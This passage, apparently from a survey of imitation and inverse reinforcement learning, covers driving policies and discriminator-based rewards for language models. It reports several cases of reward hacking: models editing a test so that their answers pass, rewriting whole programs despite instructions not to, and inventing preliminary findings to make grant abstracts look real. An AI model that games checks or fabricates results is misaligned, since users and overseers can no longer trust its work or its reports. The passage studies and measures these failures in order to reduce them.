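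An agent's earlier training also affects which goal it learns. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects that had not appeared together in training. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour. Agents trained on a second object still favoured features of the first, even when the second training stage did not reward those features.

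A designer can tell whether the policy or the reward is at fault by comparing the agent's training reward with an expert's. The mouse's reward is higher for finding the cheese than for visiting an empty corner, so its policy is at fault. The feeding robot's reward is at fault because it was higher for the failing agents (277) than for the successful ones (124).

The remedy for one fault does not fix the other. Minimising regret assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare mazes, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. If a designer calculated the feeding robot's regret from its learned reward, moving the spoon behind the head would count as good performance, and the search would target situations where the robot failed to do it. Asking an operator for reasons would not help the mouse, because its reward already depends on the cheese and what it lacks is more mazes with the cheese somewhere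 else.

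## Road driving: demonstrations and takeovers

Drivers produce an enormous number of demonstrations, but nearly all show ordinary driving. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of logs from the driverless-car company Waymo for rare and difficult situations, such as furniture on the road or a flock of birds. An automatic filter selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Two minutes of driving covered most of what could happen in Abbeel and Ng's three-lane simulator, but on real roads an agent may have years of data on following the car ahead and almost none on avoiding a falling scooter.

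### Braking because the brake light is on

A cloned driver can also fail in ordinary situations if it relies on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two policies cloned from the same driver. One receives the whole camera image, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the other receives the image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

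Ordinary accuracy figures would barely reveal the mistake. Suppose a one-minute log has ten frames per second and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. If the light lags the pedal by one frame, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two of the 600 frames, one when braking starts and one when it ends, so its accuracy is 99.7%. But on the road, a car that follows this rule and starts with the light off will never brake, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

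The same problem appears in real policies. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared driving policies trained to imitate humans with and without a record of the car's recent positions. The policy with the record predicted held-out human driving better, but it drove worse. It covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). Recent positions reveal recent actions, and a driver's next action is usually the same as the last one, so the policy could predict well by repeating the last action.

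De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, where the action appeared as a small number on the screen, the policy with this extra input made fewer errors on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points than the policy without it.

Their remedy treats each of the n inputs as either a cause of the expert's action or irrelevant to it, which gives 2ⁿ hypotheses. They train one policy to act on any subset of the inputs by hiding random subsets during training, then test it with different subsets and keep the subset that earns the most reward. In the two control tasks, this found the right inputs within tens of episodes. GAIL solved one of these tasks too, but needed about 1,500 episodes. The system can instead ask the expert about states where the subsets lead to different actions, though this didn't work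 in the Atari games. Both methods need information that the log doesn't contain. De Haan and colleagues did not test the remedy on driving.

Later researchers have found many more cases. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving policies that receive the car's speed and learn that a stopped car stays stopped. It notes that each case has so far needed either its own fix or expensive questions to an expert, and calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

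### A safety penalty added to imitation

Competent drivers rarely crash, so their logs contain little information about how bad a crash is. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) found in *ChauffeurNet* that 30 million examples were not enough for plain behavior cloning to handle complex driving. They altered recorded drives to create examples of the car colliding or leaving the road, and added penalties for both to the training objective. The resulting model could drive a real car.

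Another Waymo team, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, let the agent practise in a simulator, where it could make mistakes of its own. Their objective adds the return from a simple safety reward to the usual cloning objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. If d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle and e is how far the car is inside the edge of the road, the reward is

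$$R=\min(d-1,\,0)+\max\big(\min(e-1,\,0),\,-2\big)$$

A car 3 metres inside the edge of the road and 0.4 metres from another vehicle gets −0.6, and a car one metre off an empty road gets −2. A car at least a metre inside the edge and a metre from other vehicles gets 0. The reward penalises these dangers but doesn't otherwise describe good driving, so the agent learns speed, lane choice and traffic rules from the demonstrations. The reward matters most in situations that the demonstrations don't cover.

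The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A classifier ranked the scenes by how likely Waymo's planner was to have a collision or near miss. The table gives results for agents trained on the hardest 10% of scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road, and route progress is the distance covered as a share of the human driver's. MGAIL is a variant of GAIL that learns through the simulator's equations of motion.

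| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Route progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning and safety reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL and 55% fewer than cloning. Over all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combination and came much closer to matching the human driver's progress. The safety reward doesn't count progress, so an agent can get the maximum by hanging back. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the agent covered more distance without becoming much less safe, but a large reward made the agent worse.

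The two best methods, MGAIL and the combination, also failed in different ways. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures from each. The agent clipped another object while moving in 16 of MGAIL's failures and 8 of the combination's. Another vehicle ran into the agent after it had departed from the recorded drive in 6 of MGAIL's failures and 15 of the combination's. Other road users in this simulator repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does, so some of these collisions would probably not happen in real traffic.

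### Takeovers as a reward

A reward for keeping clear of other cars is easy to write, but it covers only a small part of what a driver knows. When an operator takes over from a supervised car that is about to do something wrong, the takeover shows both an action the operator considered right and one they considered worse. Takeovers also happen in situations that the agent's own driving has produced, where a cloned policy's errors compound. DAgger collects expert labels in such situations too, but a supervisor who can take over has to act only when something is going wrong.

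Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained a real vehicle this way on the campus roads of Tianjin University, with no other reward. At each takeover, the system assigns +1 to the operator's action and −1 to the action the agent had proposed. Reinforcement learning passes these values back to earlier actions. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, and leaving aside a bonus for varied behaviour, an action that leads directly to the rejected one gets −0.99, and an action ten steps earlier gets about −0.90. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations where the operator would have to take over.

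The vehicle behaved randomly at first, and takeovers were frequent. After 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. Takeovers increased at around 50,000 steps, when the team introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and then fell again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle completed the route by itself, and later completed a second route it had not trained on. Training took 100,000 steps at ten per second, which comes to 2.8 hours, although the paper gives about two hours.

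The campus test shows that the method can work on a real vehicle, but the simulator results are better evidence of how well it works. In simulation, the agent succeeded on 83% of unfamiliar test drives after 50,000 steps, of which a person had driven 14,800. Cloning 50,000 steps of human driving gave a success rate of zero. The best agent trained on a handwritten reward reached 77%, but it needed a million steps and had about 7,400 collisions during training, compared with 32 for the agent under human supervision.

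However, the labels are crude. The agent's action gets a value of −1 whether the operator takes over to save a pedestrian or to correct a slight wobble, and the agent gets no warning if the operator fails to notice a danger.

### One override, several comparisons

An agent that makes a mistake now will often continue it over the next few moments, and an operator may have to correct each one. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, extract more from a single override by applying it to predicted future states. In a driving simulator, the method works as follows:

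1. The agent proposes an action, and the system predicts where the car would be at each of the next ten steps (one second in all) if it kept repeating that action.
2. The operator sees the predicted path on the screen and takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road.
3. The system records the operator's action as a demonstration for the current state.
4. It also assumes that the operator would prefer the same correction in the next few predicted states, and stores a comparison for each one.

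Suppose the car is heading for a parked van and the operator steers left. With a horizon of four steps, the system records that at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds along the predicted path, steering left is better than going straight. The car never reaches those states, because the operator has already turned away, but the agent still learns not to go straight in them.

Training combines behavioural cloning on the operator's actions with a loss on the comparisons:

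$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\ln\pi(a^{+}\mid s)-\beta\ln\pi(a^{-}\mid s)\big)$$

Here a⁺ is the operator's action, a⁻ is the agent's, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the Bradley–Terry loss with β ln π in place of the reward, so the method needs no separate reward model. If β = 1 and the agent gives steering left a probability of 20% and going straight 60%, the formula gives a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 25% that the operator prefers left. Training raises this probability by making left more likely and straight less likely.

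The horizon matters because the operator chose the correction for the current state. After 0.4 seconds, steering left is probably still better than going straight, but after a full second the car might be so close to the van that it also has to brake. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the agent's shortfall that has two terms. A longer horizon increases the first, which accounts for preferences that no longer fit the predicted state, and reduces the second, which accounts for the mismatch between the states in the comparisons and those the agent visits. A horizon of four steps worked best in the driving task.

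With real operators, the agent succeeded on 76% of test drives after 10,000 steps, of which the operator drove 2,900. The next-best method, which Li and colleagues built on, succeeded on 46% and needed the operator to drive for 4,900 steps. GAIL succeeded on 14% after 20,000 steps of demonstrations and a million steps of practice.

Further tests used a trained policy in place of the person. The full method reached 81%, compared with 42% without the comparisons and 4% without cloning. The agent reached 36% when it instead imitated the operator's action in the predicted states, probably because that action isn't quite right for those states, while the comparisons require only that it be better than what the agent was doing.

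All the experiments took place in simulation, and Cai and colleagues assume that the operator always knows the right correction and carries it out accurately.

### Operators who take over late

A driver often waits to see whether the car will correct itself before taking over. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road and the car keeps its speed. Two seconds later the driver takes over and brakes hard. The log contains two seconds without braking followed by an emergency stop, and a model that imitates it learns to wait two seconds before braking. Drivers also take over when the car's plan was reasonable, and imitating those takeovers teaches the model to avoid a good manoeuvre.

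Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, worked with 11,162 takeovers from production vehicles in three Chinese cities. Their driving model plans six seconds ahead and makes a new plan ten times a second. They left ordinary driving data unchanged and looked for better training targets in the six seconds before each takeover:

1. They shift the driver's correction earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds, discarding versions that don't fit the car's speed or direction at that point.
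2. They add the model's own 32 plans and three random variations of each, since an earlier correction may be unsuitable or the takeover unnecessary.
3. A learned scorer rates all the candidates.
4. If the best candidate beats the recorded path by a set margin, it replaces that path as the training target.
5. The driving model trains on the resulting targets by imitation.

The scorer learns mainly from ordinary driving and from the driver's behaviour after a takeover, where it has to pick the candidate closest to the recorded path. Before a takeover, this requirement has a tenth of the weight, and a second loss pushes the recorded path's score below the average for the alternatives. Ren and colleagues do not assume that any particular alternative would have been better, because the car never drove it.

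They tested the models in 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. These are *closed-loop* tests, in which the model's decisions move the simulated car and determine what its cameras show next. The table gives the percentage of scenes that each model completed without a collision or an invalid plan.

| Training on takeovers | Cars cutting in | Oncoming cars | Passing obstacles | Junctions | Unprotected left turns | All |
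|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployed model) | 86.9 | 61.4 | 40.8 | 67.7 | 42.6 | 70.9 |
| Direct imitation | 84.9 | 79.0 | 38.8 | 74.1 | 63.8 | 75.3 |
| Frozen scorer as reward | 88.2 | 73.7 | 36.7 | 76.7 | 70.2 | 77.3 |
| Revised targets | 92.7 | 82.5 | 51.0 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 81.6 |

Direct imitation helped overall but made the model slightly worse at handling cars that cut in and at passing obstacles. In one scene, the deployed model braked at 2.5 m/s² and hit a pedestrian. The model trained on revised targets braked earlier and harder, at 3.8 m/s², and stopped in time.

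The comparison with the frozen scorer is informative because both methods keep a learned scorer fixed while the driving model trains. When the scorer served as the reward, training changed the model's plans in whatever way raised the score. Ren and colleagues suggest that the plans then moved away from those the scorer had trained on, as happened with frozen reward models in Atari. With revised targets, the scorer only chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so the model has much less opportunity to exploit the scorer's errors. The difference was 25 scenes out of 587, so the evidence is only suggestive.

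Another test supports the claim that corrections came late. The success rate was 75.3% with a shift of only 0.5 seconds, 75.9% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.5% with shifts of up to 2.5 seconds. Many corrections may have come about two seconds too late. But adding more random variations of the model's plans lowered the rate to 78.6%, which suggests that the results are sensitive to which candidates are on the list.

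Late takeovers are less of a problem in Cai and colleagues' method, because the operator sees the predicted path and can act before the danger is obvious. In *TakeAD* (2025), an expert policy runs in the background and takes over when certain conditions hold. This avoids relying on a person's reactions, but it requires a policy that already drives well.

### Asking which path is better

Takeovers are rare, and an operator can only respond to what the car is about to do, whereas raters can judge several possible paths through the same situation. For the rare scenes in their dataset, Xu, Lin and colleagues had experts rate three five-second paths from 0 to 10. A model's planned path receives a *rater score* based on which rated paths it is close to. The usual alternative is the *displacement error*, the average distance between the planned path and a single reference path. This penalises a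 model for passing an obstacle on the left if the reference passes it on the right, even when both paths are safe.

Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026), in *VL-DPO*, used a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose between paths. A pretrained driving model proposes 12 paths for a scene. Gemini receives camera images, a map of each path, the car's speed and its route, works through the hazards step by step, and picks the best path. This gives 11 comparisons, one between the chosen path and each of the others. Training uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), whose loss for one comparison is

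$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

where π_ref is the model before this training. If the model originally gave both paths a probability of 10% and now gives the chosen one 12% and the other 8%, the predicted preference for the chosen path rises from 50% to 60% (with β = 1).

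The full method also imitates the path that human raters scored highest. The table shows the contribution of each part of the method separately. Displacement error here is the distance from the highest-rated path rather than from the path the car originally drove.

| Training | Rater score | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's comparisons | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
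| Imitation of the highest-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and the raters' comparisons | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and Gemini's comparisons | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The paper reports that the full method raises rater score by 11.94% and reduces displacement error by 10.01%. The 10.01% is calculated from an error of 3.20 metres for the pretrained model, but the table gives 3.11 metres, which makes the reduction 7.6%. Imitation alone accounts for about 63% of the gain in rater score.

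The rater score and the error conflict twice in this table. Gemini's comparisons alone raised the rater score but moved the paths further from the one raters liked best. With imitation added, Gemini's comparisons gave a better rater score than the raters' own comparisons but a larger error. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues suggest that 11 systematic comparisons per scene teach the model more about what to avoid than three noisier human ones. But the paths Gemini picked had an average rater score of 7.30, only slightly above the 7.23 for the paths the driving model considered most likely. The tests only compared planned paths with rated ones, so they don't show how the model drives.

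### Is the path closest to the human's the best one?

Displacement error does not measure the consequences of a deviation. Suppose a driver stops 2 metres behind the car in front. A plan that stops 3 metres earlier and a plan that stops 3 metres later have the same displacement error, but the second hits the car in front. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) identify this asymmetry as a safety problem in imitation learning, along with small sideways deviations that take the car out of its lane.

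Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, found that a driving model's plans were closer to the human path in episodes that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres) than in episodes it completed (2.0 metres). The two groups may have involved different situations, but a second test avoids that problem. The researchers smoothed each plan to make it easier for the car to follow, without changing its endpoint. For the model UniAD, this moved the plans 3 centimetres further from the human path on average, while its closed-loop driving score rose from 27.8 to 37.3.

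A developer who relied on displacement error could therefore release a worse driver. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examined 12 updated versions of one planner. Six had lower displacement error than the original, but all 12 scored lower on every closed-loop measure. In one case the error fell by 1.5 metres while the driving score dropped from 0.528 to 0.454. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports that longer training on recorded driving gave the smallest displacement error among related versions of a model but also added the most at-fault failures.

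The measure still has some use. In *ContinualDrive*, changes in displacement error ranked the updated versions of that planner in much the same order as changes in closed-loop score (a rank correlation of 0.77), even though they incorrectly indicated whether the versions had improved on the original. *DriveE2E* (2025), which tests models in varied and difficult traffic, found that the model with the largest error was also the worst driver, but the model with the smallest error was not the best. Displacement error can therefore identify a very bad driver but is unreliable for choosing between good ones.

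Scores based on explicit rules seem to do better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.90 between closed-loop driving and a score that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, although it had complete data for only eight methods. Shang and colleagues used the same score in training. Imitation alone reached 82.5 points out of 100, training on the rules alone reached 87.2, and combining them reached 88.8. Applying DPO to pairs in which the rejected path was close to the human's but unsafe then raised the score to 90.0. Human drivers score 94.8. Part of the improvement is expected because the model was trained on the score used to evaluate it. However, the rules-only model collided more often than the imitation-only model, so the demonstrations contributed something that the rules did not.

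Closed-loop tests still depend partly on the human driver's path, because the surrounding cars often repeat their recorded movements, as in the tests by Lu and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues. *Lao Siji* describes a car that stops when the human driver did but sets off again later than the human did. The recorded car behind it doesn't react and runs into it, so the test counts a harmless delay as a crash.

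## Language models rewarded for answers like a person's

Developers usually train chatbots with a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers. The methods below use example answers instead. They reward a language model for writing answers that a discriminator can't distinguish from the examples, the same approach GAIL uses in control tasks.

### Multiplying a check by a resemblance score

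Some tasks can be checked automatically. For example, a patch for a faulty program passes or fails the program's tests, and developers often train models with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The reward doesn't depend on anything else about the patch, so a model can earn it by discarding the programmer's code and writing a new program, which the programmer then has to read from scratch.

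Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, proposed a method called VARL, which multiplies the result of the check by the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the output:

$$R(x,y)=\text{pass}(x,y)\times D(\phi(y),x)$$

Here x is the task, y is the model's output, pass is 1 or 0, and φ is the feature map. For bug fixing, φ removes the model's written reasoning and keeps the code, because the human examples contain only code.

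The model writes eight answers to each prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average, and less likely if it is below. The table shows the discriminator's scores for an example group of only three patches. The last two columns give each patch's reward and, in brackets, its distance from the average.

| Patch | Passes the tests | D | Check alone | VARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
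| Correct and human-looking | Yes | 0.60 | 1 (+0.33) | 0.60 (+0.38) |
| Correct but rewritten from scratch | Yes | 0.05 | 1 (+0.33) | 0.05 (−0.17) |
| Human-looking but wrong | No | 0.70 | 0 (−0.67) | 0 (−0.22) |

The check alone makes both correct patches more likely, while VARL does this only for the human-looking one. The rewrite still gets a slightly higher reward than the wrong patch, so in a group of only rewrites and failures, the rewrites would become more likely. A model that can't yet fix bugs the way people do can therefore still learn to fix them.

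The product would also stop the block-stacking robot from earning reward by dropping the blocks, but the robot would earn almost nothing for stacking them slowly unless the feature map left out speed.

Damani and colleagues use the plain probability D because the alternatives work badly as factors in a product. AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), would give the rewritten patch −2.9, while a failure gets 0, so the model would score higher by failing. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), has no upper limit, and a few huge rewards can destabilise training.

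The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the check, since its score doesn't affect the others. If it trained on failed outputs too, it could tell the model's outputs from people's just by detecting broken code. Half of the model outputs it trains on are recent, and half come from the whole of training so far. It stops updating whenever it classifies at least 80% of the latest batch correctly, so that it doesn't improve too much faster than the model. Damani and colleagues report that these measures reduced the instability of adversarial training without eliminating it.

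### Bug fixes and stories

For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 22,000 faulty programs from programming contests, each paired with a person's fix. VARL raised the share of test programs the model fixed from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the check alone did. But the model trained on the check alone tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as people's.

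One faulty program stored the result of Python's sort command, which returns nothing, and used the wrong symbol for powers. A model trained only to predict human fixes corrected the symbol but missed the sorting mistake. The model trained on the check alone wrote a new program that also failed. The VARL model corrected both mistakes and changed nothing else.

Damani and colleagues also trained a model on the discriminator's score without the check. The model learned to make small edits but fixed no more programs than before. The size of a fix is easy to see in the examples, but judging whether it is correct requires analyzing the code. If the discriminator had learned to do this, training on its score would have raised accuracy.

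Stories have no tests to pass, so Damani and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as a judge. It compared each generated story with one that a person had posted on Reddit in response to the same prompt, and the generated story passed if Gemini chose it. For the final evaluation, they switched to a stronger judge, GPT-5.5. VARL raised the share of comparisons won against human stories from 2% to 22%.

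The model trained on the check alone won slightly more often, but its stories were much less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost no human stories. Gemini apparently favored these traits, and nothing in the reward discouraged the model from repeating them. A discriminator does discourage repetition, because it can identify the model's stories by any trait that is far more common in them than in people's.

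The feature map reduced each story to a short description of its plot, style and tone, written by Gemini, and the discriminator received only that description. When Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator the full text instead, it relied heavily on length. The length of the model's stories then swung widely during training, and the stories won less often.

### A test that the model can edit

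Damani and colleagues also tried VARL on a task with a flawed check. The model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and it returns two files, its solution and the test for that solution. Its instructions are to leave the test unchanged, but it can also pass by rewriting the test to accept anything.

The demonstrations for this task came from OpenAI's model o4-mini, which cheated in a tenth of them by editing the test. The experiment therefore measures resemblance to another model rather than to a person.

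The usual method is to train a model to predict the demonstrations, then train it to pass the check, with a penalty for KL divergence from its starting point. Damani and colleagues tried several penalty strengths, and at every one, models trained this way cheated in more than 96% of their answers. The VARL model cheated in 1% of its answers, and the share of problems it solved honestly rose from 20% to 60%.

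The penalty did so little because it was much smaller than the reward for cheating. Suppose the starting model cheats in 5% of its answers. A model that always cheats, in the same ways as the starting model, diverges from it by ln 20, or 3.0 nats. At the strongest penalty tested, 0.01 per nat, this subtracts 0.03 from the reward, while each successful cheat earns 1. Damani and colleagues add that a cheating answer can reuse much of the text the starting model would have written, which keeps the divergence small.

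Under VARL, cheating rose briefly around step 30 of training and then fell almost to zero. An ideal discriminator would have this effect. If half of the model's passing answers are cheats, compared with 10% of the demonstrations, a cheating answer scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest one 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, so honest answers receive more reward.

By the same formula, though, the two scores become equal when 10% of the model's passing answers are cheats, which is the demonstrator's rate. The model's actual rate was lower, perhaps because a model that has almost stopped cheating produces too few cheats for training to reinforce. If most of the demonstrations had been cheats, the discriminator would have favoured cheating.

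Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them made little difference in bug fixing but a large difference here. If an answer gets 0 from the discriminator, marking it as a certain cheat, and 1 on the other score, adding gives it a reward of 1, more than an honest attempt that fails would get, while multiplying gives it 0.

### RARO: a policy and a critic

Many kinds of writing have example answers but no automatic check for new ones. The bug-fixing result suggests that a discriminator can't replace such a check, but other experiments have gone better. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai and colleagues trained models on example answers alone with a method called RARO, in which one language model plays two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and answers it. As the critic, it reasons about the policy's answer and an expert's answer to the same question, then either picks one as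 the expert's or declares a tie.

In the mathematical tasks, the critic receives 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for declaring a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer. The policy receives 1 when the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. A critic that can't tell the answers apart would average 0.5 by guessing, so it does better to declare a tie. Picking an answer is the better choice only when the critic is more than 55% likely to be right. Ties keep the policy from receiving 1 or 0 at random once its answers are about as good as the expert's. In one set of runs, the critic came to declare a tie about 70% of the time.

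The table compares RARO with supervised training on the same answers. For tasks where answers can be checked, it also compares RARO with reinforcement learning that rewards answers for passing the check. In the number puzzle, the model has to write an expression that makes 24 from four given numbers.

| Task | Source of the example answers | Supervised | RARO | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzle, accuracy | GPT-5 | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
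| General mathematics, accuracy | Answers supplied with the problems | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the original poem | Published poems | 5.9% | 25.0% | none |

RARO nearly matched the check on the puzzle but fell well short of it on general mathematics, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding it. Only the poems were certainly written by people, and GPT-5 judged the poetry comparisons. The rewards also fluctuated during the poetry runs.

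Cai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using a smaller model on the mathematics problems. The full method reached 41.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 38.6% without ties and to 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time. When the critic had to decide without reasoning first, it declared a tie every time, and accuracy was 35.9%. Accuracy was lowest, at 35.4%, when the critic was trained only on recent answers. The policy then appeared to cycle through a set of tricks, returning to each one once the critic could no longer detect it.

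The form of the answers may explain why RARO's critic taught correctness and VARL's discriminator didn't. The answer to a number puzzle is one short expression, which leaves little style to compare, and the critic could work through the arithmetic before deciding. VARL's discriminator had to score a whole program in a single pass.

### Telling good reasoning from an expert's style

When example answers include the expert's reasoning, a discriminator has much more text to compare and many more irrelevant differences to find. Suppose the expert writes in full sentences, the model writes in numbered steps, and the model solves 60% of the problems. If every expert solution is labelled "good" and every model solution "bad", 60% of the "bad" solutions are correct. The discriminator can still classify every solution by looking for numbered steps, so a model trained on its score learns to write full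 sentences.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels. Their method, R-AIRL, sorts the training examples like this:

- The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert's.
- The bad examples are the model's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with deliberate mistakes, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus.

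Both groups now contain both styles, so style no longer separates them. On school mathematics problems, a model trained with the plain expert-versus-model labels solved 31%, and one trained with the answer-agreement rule solved 56%. The correlation between a solution's reward and its correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 with the damaged copies added. The reward's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The damaged copies did little to improve the trained model's accuracy, but they made the reward better at picking the best of 16 solutions. Picking this way raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, compared with 8 without the copies.

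Fanconi and colleagues compared R-AIRL with supervised training for three models on three sets of problems. The best version of R-AIRL did better in seven of the nine cases, and both exceptions involved Llama 3.1 8B. The version that scored only the end of a solution usually did best. Scoring every token gives the model more detailed feedback but passes on more of the discriminator's mistakes. With Qwen2.5-7B on the school problems, accuracy was 86% when the discriminator scored only the end and 38% when it scored every token.

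Comparing the model's final answer with the expert's is close to an external check, because the expert's answer is normally correct, though Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no such check. Rewarding the model only for a correct final answer beat the best version of R-AIRL in all nine cases.

Unlike such a check, the learned reward can indicate where a solution goes wrong. The researchers added one mistake to each of a set of correct solutions and looked for the largest drop in the reward from one token to the next. That drop was within seven tokens of the mistake in 55% to 81% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 32% by chance.

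### RAL: larger judges

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, present RAL, a method that trains a separate language model as a judge. The judge is given the question and the final answer, and it estimates the probability that the answer came from the examples, without reasoning first. This probability is the only reward, and the method uses neither a check nor expert reasoning. The judge can be much larger than the model it trains.

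Bou and colleagues tested RAL on three tasks with a check that they used only for evaluation. The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers, the number task with an editable test, and working out a molecule's chemical formula from a written description of its structure. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and the judge's size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Supervised | Check alone | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
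|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 (0.6) | 94.9 (4) |
| Editable test | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 (1.7) | 87.8 (32) |
| Chemical formula | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 (8) | 81.6 (32) |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched or beat training with the check on all three. RAL also required longer training, because the judge has to learn to recognize good answers while the model learns to produce them. On chemical formulas, supervised training beat every kind of reinforcement learning. Bou and colleagues suggest that this task needs less explicit reasoning.

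A learned score can work better than an exact check because it can distinguish wrong answers from each other. If all the model's attempts at a multiplication are wrong, the check gives each one 0 and the model learns nothing. The judge may give 0.3 to an answer that is off by one digit and 0.05 to one that is off by half. Judges, especially the larger ones, did tend to give higher scores to answers closer to the truth.

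Bou and colleagues saw little cheating on the task where the model could edit the test. They point out that Damani and colleagues had started from a model trained on demonstrations of cheating. RAL also doesn't run the test to compute the reward, so editing the test doesn't increase the reward unless the edit makes the answer look more like the examples.

For open-ended writing, Bou and colleagues asked a model for a credible research abstract without naming a subject. All the example abstracts were biomedical, and RAL's model learned to write about a wide range of topics, almost all of them biomedical. They also trained a model against a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They showed the judge each abstract beside a real one and told it that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose throughout, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. The frozen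 judge was also a different model and had never trained on the examples, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

The most realistic test was writing abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles. Evaluators saw a real abstract and a generated one and had to identify which was generated, so an error rate of 50% would mean they couldn't tell them apart. The human evaluators all had or were studying for a biomedical PhD.

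| Author of the generated abstract | Errors, human experts | Errors, five AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| RAL | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

Before RAL, the same model had already misled the human experts 44% of the time, and the 55% has a margin of error of nine points either way. The AI judges' results are clearer evidence of improvement, because those judges had misidentified at most 4% of the model's abstracts before training.

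RAL's model learned to include preliminary findings in its grant abstracts, as real ones often do. It had only the title to work from, so it must have made the findings up. The judge could not detect this, and rewarded the made-up findings because they made the abstract look real. Bou and colleagues suggest giving real results to both the model and the judge.

### PARED: eight features that a designer can inspect

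Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, gave their discriminator very little to look at. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, both from the language model Gemma 3 27B
- the answer's share of each of five topics, which an algorithm extracts from the words used
- the answer's length

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and the product of each pair, for a total of 44 terms. A designer can read the weight on each term. This is close to Abbeel and Ng's approach, except that the squares and products let the discriminator detect differences in the features' spread as well as their averages. The reward is log D.

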